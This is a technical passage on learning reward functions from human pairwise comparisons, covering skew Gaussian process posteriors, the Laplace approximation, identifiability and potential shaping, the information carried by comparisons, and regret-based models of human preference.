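The Laplace approximation is symmetric, so it misses the skew that the true posterior usually has. In *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes*, Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2020) showed that the exact posterior under the probit link is a *skew Gaussian process*, which generalises the Gaussian process by adding parameters that allow the distribution to be asymmetric. Their result holds for any matrix of linear comparisons, so the rows can be differences in visit counts.

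With $c=1$, the perceived gaps in return are $\mathbf{q}=X\mathbf{r}+\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$, where the entries of $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ are the perception errors behind the probit link and are independent standard Gaussians. These gaps are jointly Gaussian with the rewards. From the answers, we learn only that every entry of $\mathbf{q}$ is positive, and conditioning the joint Gaussian on this fact gives the skew posterior.

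Benavoli and Azzimonti turn this into a sampling method with two steps:

1. Draw the perceived gaps from a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance $XKX^{\top}+I$, restricted to positive values.
2. Draw the rewards from the ordinary Gaussian posterior that would apply if somebody had measured those gaps. Its mean is $KX^{\top}(XKX^{\top}+I)^{-1}\mathbf{q}$.

The second step is label regression on differences with $s^2=1$, with $\mathbf{q}$ in place of the labels. So the exact method fills in the missing numbers many times with values consistent with the answers, whereas label regression always fills in 1/2. For the single answer in favour of AAA, the perceived gap averages 2.39, with a wide spread. The person's one-bit answer leaves this gap uncertain, and the exact posterior includes that uncertainty.

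The logistic link has no such closed form, but the probit result extends to other kinds of data. *A unified framework for closed-form nonparametric regression, classification, preference and mixed problems* (2020) proves that a skew Gaussian process prior combined with a probit likelihood gives a skew Gaussian process posterior. The framework also covers numerical measurements, so a few reported returns could fix the level and scale of the rewards while comparisons supply the remaining information.

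### How large the error is

Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga call the Laplace approximation "very poor" for preferences. A common alternative, *expectation propagation*, replaces each link value with a Gaussian factor and adjusts the factors until the means and variances match those the true link values would produce. It matches the true mean and variance exactly when there is only one comparison.

With the probit link, we can check both approximations by hand. The table uses one answer, with $K=I$ and $c=1$. The first four rows are for AAA against ABB. In the last four, the runs are ten times as long, with 30 A's in the preferred run and 10 A's and 20 B's in the other.

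| Quantity | Exact | Laplace | Expectation propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps: mean gap in return | 2.13 | 1.37 | 2.13 |
| 3 steps: standard deviation | 1.86 | 1.60 | 1.86 |
| 3 steps: chance that the rejected run is better | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 3 steps: chance of the same answer next time | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| 30 steps: mean gap in return | 22.6 | 3.1 | 22.6 |
| 30 steps: standard deviation | 17.1 | 8.8 | 17.1 |
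| 30 steps: chance that the rejected run is better | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| 30 steps: chance of the same answer next time | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.91 |

The Laplace approximation is usable for the short runs, but for the long runs it gives a 36% chance that the person chose the worse run, when the exact figure is about 1%. The prior standard deviation of the gap is 28 for the long runs, while the perception error is still 1, so the person's answer acts almost like a strict rule that the gap must be positive. The posterior density is highest just above zero, but most of the probability lies much further out, so a Gaussian centred on the peak misses most of it.

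The Laplace error therefore depends on the size of the gap under the prior relative to the noise, and long trajectories widen the gap unless one adjusts the kernel. Dividing the signal variance by 100 would return all the 30-step probabilities to their three-step values. Contradictory answers also reduce the error, because they bound the gap on both sides. In the earlier table, the Laplace and exact results are closest for the even split.

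In the extreme case of a noiseless link, the exact posterior is the prior restricted to rewards that reproduce every answer. Its peak is at $\mathbf{r}=\mathbf{0}$, on the edge of the allowed region, where the Laplace approximation does not apply. Benavoli and Azzimonti prove that the probit likelihood approaches the noiseless one as the noise shrinks, provided the answers are consistent. A probit model with little noise can therefore approximate the noiseless model, but only if the inference method can handle the posterior's skew.

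Takeno and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Practical Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Skew Gaussian Processes*, found the same weakness in preferential Bayesian optimization, which searches for the best option using only comparisons. Gaussian approximations could badly mispredict which option would win. Citing their work, Benavoli and Azzimonti conclude that sampling is more accurate than the Laplace approximation, expectation propagation and variational methods (which choose the closest distribution from a simple family).

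### The cost of sampling

The hard part of sampling is the first step, drawing perceived gaps that are all positive. With 50 comparisons, drawing from the unrestricted Gaussian and discarding any draw with a negative gap would almost never succeed. Gibbs sampling redraws one gap at a time while holding the others fixed, so each draw needs only a one-dimensional Gaussian restricted to positive values.

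Benavoli and Azzimonti use *linear elliptical slice sampling*. It starts from a point that satisfies all the constraints, draws a second point from the unrestricted Gaussian and forms an ellipse through both. It then directly calculates which arcs of the ellipse satisfy every constraint and picks a random point on those arcs as the next sample. It never rejects a draw, but successive samples are similar, so one needs many of them.

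They illustrate sampling with a simulated person's preferences among room temperatures from 10 to 25 degrees, using a noiseless link and 60,000 samples. After 19 comparisons, it was still unclear from the model whether the person preferred 20 degrees to 18. After 40, the model gave the right answer a probability close to 1, although no comparison had included that pair. The results were similar with a probit link and two wrong answers among the first 19.

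Takeno and colleagues made Gibbs sampling faster than earlier samplers for this posterior but still found it slow enough to be a bottleneck. The Laplace approximation needs only a few Newton steps. Each step inverts a matrix of the same size as in label regression, which takes on the order of 125,000 operations for 50 comparisons. Exact sampling also has to factorise such matrices and then run the chain. For large datasets, Benavoli and Azzimonti use inducing points with a variational approximation, which is no longer exact.

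The Gaussian form is convenient in other ways. *DT-PBO* (2025), which learns preferences with decision trees, keeps the Laplace approximation because it is computationally simple. *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning* (2026) derives an exact rule for choosing comparisons under an ordinary Gaussian process and leaves the skew version to future work.

### Fitting the noise scale and the kernel

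The noise scale $c$, the lengthscale and the signal variance all affect the posterior. The usual way to choose them is to maximise the *marginal likelihood*, the probability of all the answers averaged over the prior:

$$p(\mathcal{D}\mid\theta)=\int P(\mathcal{D}\mid\mathbf{r})\,p(\mathbf{r}\mid\theta)\,d\mathbf{r},$$

where $\theta$ stands for the settings. With a probit link, this is the probability that every perceived gap is positive, which is expensive to compute for many comparisons. The Laplace approximation gives a cheaper estimate:

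$$\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid\theta)\approx -S(\hat{\mathbf{r}})-\tfrac12\log\det(I+K\Lambda).$$

For the single logistic comparison of AAA with ABB, this gives a probability of 0.48. The true value is 0.5 whatever the settings are, because under a zero-mean prior either run is equally likely to be preferred. A single answer therefore contains no information about the kernel or the noise.

Even a second answer adds very little information about the prior's settings. Suppose two people prefer AAA to ABB under a probit link with $c=1$ and unit reward variances. The marginal likelihood of both answers is 0.42 if the rewards of A and B are independent and 0.40 if they have a correlation of 0.5. Fitting several settings to a few dozen such answers can easily give unreliable values.

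Benavoli and Azzimonti use the Laplace approximation to choose the settings and then sample the posterior given those settings, which limits the effect of the approximation's errors. Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga fix the noise scale, fit the kernel's variance and replace the probability, which is slow to compute, with a bound. Fixing either the noise scale or the kernel's variance is sensible because, as *DT-PBO* notes for independent priors, the fit depends only on the ratio of the noise variance to the prior variance. *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* instead samples the kernel settings and the hidden values together. This takes more computation, but the resulting uncertainty includes uncertainty about the kernel, which matters most when there are few answers.

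## What comparisons cannot reveal about the reward

Some changes to the reward function leave the probability of every answer the same, so no inference method can detect them, however many comparisons it uses. Other properties of the reward do affect the answers, but each answer carries so little information about them that measuring them takes many comparisons.

### Changes that leave every answer the same

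Every link function depends on the rewards only through the gap in return $\mathbf{x}^{\top}\mathbf{r}$, where $\mathbf{x}$ is the difference in visit counts between two runs. Suppose a vector $\mathbf{v}$ satisfies

$$\mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{x}=0 \quad\text{for every difference } \mathbf{x} \text{ that two runs can produce.}$$

Then $\mathbf{r}$ and $\mathbf{r}+\mathbf{v}$ give every pair of runs the same gap, so each answer has the same probability under both. The likelihood is therefore flat along $\mathbf{v}$ for any link function and any amount of data. If $K$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, perpendicular directions are independent under the prior, and the posterior along $\mathbf{v}$ is the same as the prior.

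With other kernels, the estimate along $\mathbf{v}$ can move, but only because of correlations in the prior. Suppose the rewards of A and B have independent priors with mean 0 and variances 4 and 1. Comparisons of equally long runs depend only on $r_A-r_B$. If the answers show that this difference is 5, the posterior means are 4 for A and −1 for B, so the estimated average reward rises from 0 to 1.5. This rise comes entirely from the assumption that A's reward is more variable than B's.

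When all runs have the same length, the entries of $\mathbf{x}$ add up to zero, so comparisons cannot detect a constant added to every step reward, as with AAA and ABB. Other undetectable changes depend on the task. If every run includes exactly one pick-up and one put-down, the entries of $\mathbf{x}$ for those two events are always zero, so comparisons don't reveal even the sum of their rewards, which measured returns would.

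Exact returns would reveal only slightly more than comparisons. Unlimited comparisons with a known link determine the gap in return between any two runs, so knowing the return of one reference run is enough to calculate all the others. That one return is the only information that unlimited exact returns would add. The rest of the credit assignment ambiguity exists with measured returns too.

The missing number also doesn't affect planning in the environment that produced the runs. The difference between two policies' expected visitation frequencies, $\mathbf{d}_\pi-\mathbf{d}_{\pi'}$, is an average of differences between runs, so $\mathbf{v}^{\top}(\mathbf{d}_\pi-\mathbf{d}_{\pi'})=0$, and adding $\mathbf{v}$ to the rewards doesn't change the difference between their expected returns.

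### When the invisible part matters

Reward functions that fit the comparisons equally well can lead the agent to different choices in situations the comparisons didn't cover. Suppose people judge clips of equal length, but the robot's episodes end when it delivers the cup. Adding a constant $\delta$ to every step's reward doesn't change the fit to the clips, but it changes the careful run's return to $6+40\delta$ and the hurried run's to $3+20\delta$. With $\delta=-0.2$ these are −2 and −1, so the hurried run has the higher return despite the spill. With $\delta=0.2$ an ordinary step earns 0.1, so a robot that wanders for 200 steps without delivering anything collects 20, more than the careful run's 14.

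Comparing complete runs of different lengths solves this problem, because the entries of $\mathbf{x}$ then add up to the difference in length.

The same issue arises in deciding whether to start a task or when to give up. The person may prefer the careful run to the hurried one and still wish the robot had left the cup alone. Asking the person to compare a run with doing nothing settles this. Doing nothing has no steps and a return of zero, so $\mathbf{x}$ is the run's visit counts, and the answer depends on the sign of the run's return.

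A new environment can also separate steps that always occurred together. If a second robot puts the cup down, the split between the rewards for picking it up and putting it down starts to matter, and only the prior determines that split.

### Potential shaping

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out which reward functions remain indistinguishable after unlimited data of various kinds. In their setting, unlike the one used so far, runs never end, later rewards shrink by a discount factor $\gamma$, and the reward may depend on the next state $s'$ as well as on $s$ and $a$.

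The main ambiguity in this setting is *potential shaping*. Take any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and replace the reward by

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Along a run, each $\Phi$ appears once with a plus sign, when the agent enters a state, and once with a minus sign, when it moves on. Everything cancels except the first term:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0).$$

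If every starting state has the same potential $k$, all returns fall by $k$ and no comparison changes. For example, suppose $\gamma=0.9$ and the potential is 1 in the kitchen doorway and 0 elsewhere. The robot gains 0.9 for entering the doorway and loses 1 for leaving it one step later. Discounting reduces that loss to 0.9, so the two cancel. A learned reward function could therefore include a large bonus for entering doorways even though the person doesn't care about them. Adding a constant $\delta$ to every step is the special case where $\Phi=-\delta/(1-\gamma)$ everywhere.

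The table summarizes the theorems of Skalse and colleagues. "Fragments" are pieces of runs, and a piece can be any length, including a single transition or no transitions. In every row, the rewards of transitions that can't appear in the data also remain unknown.

| Unlimited data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Exact returns of full runs | Shaping with zero potential at the start |
| Logistic comparisons of full runs | Shaping with equal potential at all starting states |
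| Logistic comparisons of fragments | Nothing else |
| Noiseless comparisons of full runs | At least shaping with equal starting potential, and the scale |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | At least the scale; at most any order-preserving change that keeps zero at zero |

The first two rows again differ by a single number, the common potential $k$. Comparisons of fragments remove this ambiguity, since the person can compare a single step with an empty fragment. These results hold only if the logistic link is exactly right and its noise level is known. Skalse and colleagues point out that real data sets are small and that people rarely follow the assumed model exactly.

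In the finite, undiscounted setting of this report's earlier examples, the shaping terms add up to $\Phi(s_{h+1})-\Phi(s_1)$. Shaping then has no effect on comparisons only if all runs also end in states of equal potential. If the reward depends only on $s$ and $a$, the shaping term must too, which it does when the state and action determine the next state.

Potential shaping leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment with the same discount factor, provided the potential is zero wherever an episode ends. This condition is why a constant bonus can change the best policy in a task that can end, though not in an endless one. Errors in the rewards for transitions that were unreachable during training can also change the best policy in a new environment. If the robot moves to a house with stairs, for example, its learned reward for falling down them depends entirely on the prior.

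### What an ordering leaves open

The bottom two rows of the table show that a person who never makes a mistake reveals less about the reward than one who does. Perfect answers give only the order of the runs. With a logistic link, the person errs more often when two runs are closer in reward, so the error rate also reveals the size of the gap between them.

A ranking of trajectories is enough if the agent can choose its trajectory exactly, because it only needs the top-ranked one. It may not be enough when actions have random results. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) gives an example with three outcomes. One action always leads to the middle outcome, and the other leads to the best or the worst with equal probability. Rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1 for the best, middle and worst outcomes fit the person's ranking, and so do 1, 0 and −0.5. The safe action earns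 0 in both cases, but the gamble averages −0.25 with the first set of rewards and 0.25 with the second. The best action therefore depends on the relative sizes of the differences between rewards, which error-free comparisons of the outcomes don't reveal.

Runs with many steps can partly solve this problem, because the person can compare runs that mix the steps in different proportions. Suppose A is worth 1, B is worth 0 and C is worth 0.62, and the robot can produce any mixture of them in a run of 40 steps. A run of 40 C's has a return of 24.8, so it beats a run of 24 A's and 16 B's but loses to one of 25 A's and 15 B's. If the person answers both comparisons correctly, the answers place C between 0.600 and 0.625 on the scale from B to A. Wang and colleagues' example does not allow such comparisons because each run contains only one outcome.

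Error rates reveal the sizes of reward differences only if the link between reward differences and choice probabilities is known. Wang and colleagues construct a case in which a person prefers the best outcome to the middle one 70% of the time, the middle one to the worst 80% of the time, and the best to the worst 90.3% of the time. A logistic link explains these figures with rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386, and a piecewise-linear link explains them equally well with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3. A gamble that gives the best outcome with probability 0.61 and the worst with probability 0.39 is slightly worse than the middle outcome under the logistic link but slightly better under the piecewise-linear one. (The paper prints the two probabilities the other way round, which would make the gamble worse under both links.) The two links rank such a gamble differently against the middle outcome only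 when the probability of the best outcome is between 0.60 and 0.62.

Even when the labels are known to follow a logistic model, they don't determine the scale of the reward. The label probabilities depend only on $\mathbf{r}/c$, so doubling both the rewards and $c$ leaves them unchanged. For example, if the labeler picks the worse of two trajectories 5% of the time, their returns differ by $2.9c$, but $c$ is unknown. The scale doesn't matter for planning with the learned reward alone, but it does if a designer wants to subtract the robot's electricity bill from that reward.

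### How much one answer is worth

The answer to a comparison provides at most one bit of information, and most provide less. If the first comparison is between AAA and ABB, it provides 0.46 bits on average, assuming independent unit-variance rewards and a logistic link with $c=1$. Measuring both returns instead, each with an error variance of 1, would provide 2.8 bits, of which about 1.2 concern the difference between the returns.

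The kitchen floor has 300 step rewards, and equal-length comparisons can reveal 299 directions in the space of those rewards. Under an independent Gaussian prior, halving the standard deviation in each direction requires 299 bits. Each answer gives at most one bit, so this takes at least 299 answers. A kernel lowers that number by correlating the rewards.

*Fisher information* gives a finer measure. It describes how sharply data distinguish a parameter value from its close neighbours, and with plenty of data its inverse approximates the covariance of the estimates. For one logistic answer, let $a$ be 1 if the person prefers the second run and 0 otherwise, and let $p$ be the probability that $a=1$. The gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the rewards is $(a-p)\,\mathbf{x}/c$. Since $a$ has variance $p(1-p)$, the expected product of this gradient with itself is

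$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{p(1-p)}{c^2}\,\mathbf{x}\mathbf{x}^{\top}.$$

An invisible direction $\mathbf{v}$ has $\mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathcal{I}\mathbf{v}=0$ for every comparison. The information in a visible direction is positive but can be very small, because $p(1-p)$ approaches zero as the difference between the two runs' total rewards grows.

A numerical measurement of the gap with error variance $q$ has Fisher information $\mathbf{x}\mathbf{x}^{\top}/q$. One answer therefore gives as much information as a measurement with $q=c^2/(p(1-p))$, the noise variance that the Laplace approximation gives each comparison. If the person forms a noisy impression of the gap, with the error distribution behind the logistic link, reporting only which run looked better gives a fraction of the information that reporting the impression as a number would. The last column of the table lists this fraction.

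| True gap | Chance of preferring the better run | Equivalent error variance | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | $4c^2$ | 75% |
| $c$ | 73% | $5.1c^2$ | 59% |
| $3c$ | 95% | $22c^2$ | 14% |
| $5c$ | 99.3% | $150c^2$ | 2% |
| $10c$ | 99.995% | $22{,}028c^2$ | 0.01% |

When two runs are nearly equal, reducing the impression of the gap to one bit loses only a quarter of the information. At a gap of $5c$, an answer gives about 1/38 as much information as at a tie. Measuring both returns, each with error variance $s^2$, would instead estimate the gap with variance $2s^2$, whatever its size. Numerical returns therefore have their greatest advantage over comparisons when one run is obviously better.

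Fisher information measures only how well the answers determine the size of a gap. A lopsided comparison can still be useful early on, when it isn't yet clear which run is better, because a single answer almost settles the order.

For a given gap, the answers are most informative about its size when $c$ is the gap divided by 2.4, where the person errs about 8% of the time. A more careful person makes too few errors for us to estimate the gap well, and a more careless person's answers are mostly noise.

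Intermediate runs help for the same reason. Suppose two runs differ by $10c$ and $N$ answers are available. If every answer compares the two runs directly, the variance of the estimated gap is about $22{,}028c^2/N$ for large $N$. If three other runs divide the gap into four steps of $2.5c$, splitting the answers evenly among the steps and adding up the estimates reduces the variance to about $228c^2/N$, nearly a hundred times less.

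Errors accumulate along longer chains of comparisons. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) analyses $d$ items whose qualities lie in a fixed range. The total squared error of the best method grows as $d^2/n$ when the $n$ answers are spread over all pairs, or over pairs that all include one central item. The error grows at least as fast as $d^3/n$ if people compare each item only with its neighbours in a line. A learning agent that always compares its latest run with the one before builds such a line, so it may estimate the gap between its early and late runs poorly.

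### Why some theorems find little loss

Wang and colleagues argue that learning from preferences is not much harder than learning from rewards. Their proof uses an interface that lets an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm run on comparisons. The interface keeps a set of reward functions consistent with the answers so far, plus a reference run $\tau_0$ from a random policy. When the algorithm requests the reward of a run $\tau$, the interface checks whether all the functions in the set give roughly the same value for $R(\tau)-R(\tau_0)$. If they do, it returns that value without asking anyone. Otherwise, it has a person compare $\tau$ with $\tau_0$ many times, applies the inverse link function to the win rate to estimate the reward difference, and removes the reward functions that don't fit the estimate.

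The algorithm then needs no more interaction with the environment than it would with real rewards, provided it tolerates small errors in the rewards. It also never needs the return of $\tau_0$, the only number that comparisons can't determine.

The bound on the number of human answers grows as $1/\alpha^2$, where $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the link over all possible gaps in return. For a logistic link with $c=1$, $1/\alpha^2$ is 16 if all runs have nearly equal returns but about 485 million if returns can differ by 10. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that $\alpha$ can shrink exponentially with the length of the runs, and conjecture that a better analysis could avoid this. This is an upper bound, so fewer answers may be enough. But using a random run as the reference makes the problem worse, because a good run beats it almost every time, and such answers carry the least information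 about the size of the gap.

Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*, avoid most of this difficulty by choosing better pairs. They study how to find the best of many options with a kernel model and a logistic link. An earlier bound for this problem contained $\kappa^2$, where $\kappa$ is the largest value of 1 over the link's slope. They note that $\kappa$ exceeds 22,028 if the options' values can range from −5 to 5.

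In each round, the algorithm repeatedly queries the pair whose comparison is most uncertain under the kernel model. At the end of the round, it discards every option that is very unlikely to be the best. The surviving options become more alike, so later comparisons fall on the steep part of the link, where 1 over the slope is close to 4.

With $T$ comparisons, the regret is at most of order $\sqrt{\Gamma(T)\,T}$ up to logarithmic factors, where $\Gamma(T)$ measures how much one can learn from $T$ observations under the kernel. The best methods that use numerical measurements achieve the same rate. Kayal and colleagues conclude that finding a nearly optimal option takes the same order of samples with either kind of feedback.

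Bounds of the same order can still differ by a large constant factor. The bound holds only after a minimum number of comparisons, and the confidence interval for the first round still contains the full $\kappa$. Kayal and colleagues describe as informal their argument that no method could do better, because the known lower bound assumes Gaussian noise rather than a logistic link. Their experiments, which include restaurant recommendations from Yelp reviews, compare the algorithm with another preference method but not with one that receives numerical feedback.

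An algorithm that seeks the best policy for one environment can ignore poor options once it has ruled them out, so it never measures how poor they are. This is less satisfactory for a reward function that someone wants to reuse, since a step that appears only in bad runs may be unavoidable elsewhere. An agent chooses policies, not runs, so it can't always produce two nearly equal runs to compare. Pavlovic and colleagues nevertheless prove that an agent in a continuous environment can approach the best policy with one label per episode.

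### When people compare better than they score

The calculations so far assumed a fixed amount of noise in numerical feedback, but people's scores may be much noisier than their comparisons. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) tested this in seven experiments on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. In each, 100 workers answered the same questions in one of two randomly assigned forms. Some gave a number for each item, and others chose the larger of two items. The researchers then turned the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors. For taglines and search results, which have no correct answer, "error" means disagreement between workers.

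| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
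| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

The table suggests that people don't compare two items by scoring each and picking the higher score. If they did, asking for the scores could never be worse than asking for the comparison. However, the times are for whole tasks, and pairing the questions reduces the number of answers, so the time saved per answer is probably smaller.

Comparisons with less error per answer don't necessarily give better estimates than scores, because each score carries more detail. Shah and colleagues prove that with either kind of feedback, the error of the best method depends in the same way on the number of items and answers. Which kind is better therefore depends on the noise levels, not on the size of the data set. But the theorem's bounds are too loose to show at what noise levels comparisons become better. If the largest quality equals the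 noise standard deviation, the upper and lower bounds on the error from comparisons differ by a factor of about 570 million.

They repeatedly drew five workers from each group and estimated the underlying quantities. For city distances, the mean squared error was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with scores. For piano notes, it was 0.444 with comparisons and 0.508 with scores, a small difference given how much the results varied between draws. For spelling mistakes, scores were slightly better, with an error of 0.350 compared with 0.358 for comparisons. Comparisons recovered the order of the items better in all three tasks.

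Before computing these errors, the researchers rescaled the estimates to run from −1 to 1. This supplied the level and the scale, which comparisons alone can't provide. The experiments also used single items that a worker can see or hear in a moment. A person comparing two robot runs has to watch and remember both, and none of the seven tasks tests that.

### Adding a few numbers

A single measured return can provide information about the missing level. If a run has visit counts $\mathbf{z}$, measuring its return with error variance $s^2$ adds $\mathbf{z}\mathbf{z}^{\top}/s^2$ to the Fisher information. This includes information about the level because the entries of $\mathbf{z}$ sum to $h$ rather than zero. In the example with AAA and ABB, one comparison with a logistic link left the variance of $(r_A+r_B)/\sqrt2$ at its prior value of 1. Measuring the return of AAA with an error variance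 of 1 would reduce it to 0.55. With both the measurement and the comparison, the Laplace approximation gives 0.45, because comparing A with B also provides information about the level once A's reward is roughly known.

The numbers don't have to come from the same person. *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* tunes five settings of a self-driving car's trajectory planner to a passenger's taste. A statistical model of how various people drive first assigns a numerical score to 100 simulated drives. The more successful of two versions then models the passenger's hidden value as

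$$g_{\text{passenger}}(\xi) = g_{\text{drivers}}(\xi)+\delta(\xi),$$

where $\xi$ stands for the settings and both terms on the right are Gaussian processes. The scores determine $g_{\text{drivers}}$, and the passenger's comparisons determine the correction $\delta$.

Before the first comparison, both versions had already found settings as good as those a preference-only method found after about 10 to 15 comparisons (20 to 30 drives). They also showed the passenger fewer unpleasant drives. The other version, which had to learn from the data how strongly the scores and preferences were related, was less consistent.

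The experiment ran five trials with a simulated passenger, whose preferences came from a model of one real driver. The head start depends on the passenger resembling other drivers. If the scores were misleading, the passenger's comparisons would first have to correct them. Comparisons can't correct the level or scale of the result, so both would still come from the drivers' model.

### Asking whether a run is good enough

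People can also supply the level without giving numbers, by judging whether a single run passes some standard. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, use two such standards to train reward models for language models. They assume that people's valuation of a response is Gaussian with mean $r$ and standard deviation $s$, both of which can differ between responses. A person prefers response 1 to response 2 with probability

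$$\Phi\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right).$$

Comparisons again leave the level and the scale open, and here the scale is shared by the means and the standard deviations.

Now let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the probabilities that a response exceeds two thresholds $\tau_1<\tau_2$. Each satisfies $r-\tau_k = s\,\Phi^{-1}(q_k)$, and solving the two equations gives

$$s=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{\Phi^{-1}(q_1)-\Phi^{-1}(q_2)}, \qquad r=\tau_1+s\,\Phi^{-1}(q_1).$$

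If 84% of judges place a response above a threshold of 0 and 50% place it above a threshold of 1, then $s=1$ and $r=1$.

With a probit link and the same noise level for all runs, comparisons between a robot's runs determine the differences in their returns in units of the noise. Judging runs against a threshold, such as "better than not fetching the cup", also fixes the absolute level of the returns. A second threshold at a known distance from the first fixes their scale.

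Fang and colleagues tested their method on four data sets in which annotators often disagreed. With one of these, MultiPref, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, an ordinary logistic reward model scored 71.7% on the RewardBench benchmark. A Gaussian model without thresholds scored 73.2%, and three versions with thresholds scored 78.4% to 82.1%. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, the version that used DeepSeek-V4-Flash as a judge scored 58.2%, slightly below the ordinary model's 59.3%. In tests with a smaller model, the method beat nearly all the alternatives with half of the threshold labels.

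These gains are weak evidence that fixing the level and scale helps, because both benchmarks measure how well a model predicts comparisons, and those predictions are the same for every level and scale. The improvement must have another cause, most likely the extra information in the threshold labels, which only the models with thresholds received. Those labels came from another reward model or from large language model judges. A direct test would need a decision that depends on the level, such as whether to give a response at all.

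## When a trajectory's worth is not a sum of step rewards

Every model so far assumes that a person compares two runs by adding up the hidden rewards of their steps. Testing this requires people's answers in a task where the true step rewards are known.

### Outcomes or decisions

Suppose the cup robot stands ten steps from the table, and every step has a reward of −0.1. In one clip it takes two steps towards the table, and in another it takes two steps away. The rewards in each clip add up to −0.2, so under the additive model the person should be indifferent between them. Most people would probably prefer the clip where the robot approaches the table.

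Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people compare the *regret* of the two clips. In most of the literature, regret means an agent's total loss over all its episodes. Here it is the return lost through poor decisions within one clip. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest expected return the agent can still get from state $s$ onward. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

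$$V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big).$$

Setting the cup down earns 10, so $V^*$ is 9 at ten steps from the table, 9.2 at eight steps and 8.8 at twelve. The clip that approaches the table has a regret of 0, and the clip that moves away has a regret of 0.4. With a logistic link and a temperature of 1, a person who compares regrets picks the approaching clip 60% of the time.

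Knox and colleagues tested both models with a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. A van gains 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. Each move subtracts 1 on ordinary road and 2 on brick, coins add 1, and roadblocks subtract 1. The researchers recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, explained these values as dollars and let them play. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After excluding people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

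Each model's score is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual answer, so lower is better. Random guessing scores 0.69, summed reward scored 0.62 and regret scored 0.57, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 50%, 54% and 57%. Regret predicts people's choices better than summed reward, but neither model predicts individual answers well. Part of the error is unavoidable because people could also answer "same", and any model scores at least 0.69 on such an answer.

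A second analysis held the gap in summed reward fixed, at −1 and then at −2. At both values, people still tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's prospects more, with rank correlations of at least 0.3. So the states where a clip starts and ends affect people's judgments separately from the rewards collected in between.

The regret model also needed fewer answers to learn a good policy. When the researchers split the answers into sets of about 18 to 91, it produced a nearly optimal policy more often than the additive model. With about 180 answers or more, both models always produced one. The comparison favored the additive model, because the researchers had collected a second batch of answers purely to help it. Without that batch, the additive model led to policies worse than moving at random.

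### What this means for complete runs

The evidence against sums is weaker for complete runs than for clips. A person who watches a run to its end doesn't have to guess how it would end. If two runs start in the same state and both reach the end of the task in a deterministic environment, their $V^*$ terms are identical and cancel. Knox and colleagues note that the two models then give the same probabilities. The careful and the hurried run with the cup differ by 3 in return, so they also differ by 3 in regret.

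The models also differ when the environment is random, as on a slippery floor. Knox and colleagues measure regret by the quality of each decision, regardless of luck. If the robot chooses the best action but slips anyway, the spill lowers the return but adds nothing to the regret. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by either the decision or the outcome, depending on how they are trained and how the question is asked. Their human data come from a deterministic game, so the data don't settle whether people would forgive such a spill.

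*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what a method learns if it assumes that people compare sums of rewards when they actually compare regrets. The regret of a clip is minus the sum of the *optimal advantages* $A^*(s,a)$ of its steps. The advantage of an action is 0 if the action is optimal, and otherwise minus the expected return that the action gives up. The gap between two clips is therefore $\mathbf{x}^{\top}\mathbf{A}^*$, where $\mathbf{x}$ is the usual difference in visit counts, so a Gaussian process on steps will estimate $A^*$ instead of the reward $r$.

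In the original environment, this error can be harmless. Optimal actions have the highest advantage in every state, so an agent that maximises summed advantages still behaves optimally. But comparisons of equally long clips don't determine the constant added to every advantage, and if the learned constant is slightly too high, the robot can again put off finishing the task. Advantages also depend on the environment. In the example, a step towards the table has an advantage of 0 and a step away from it has −0.2. If someone moves the table to the other end of the room, the learned values will penalise every step towards its new position, whereas the true reward of −0.1 per step stays correct.

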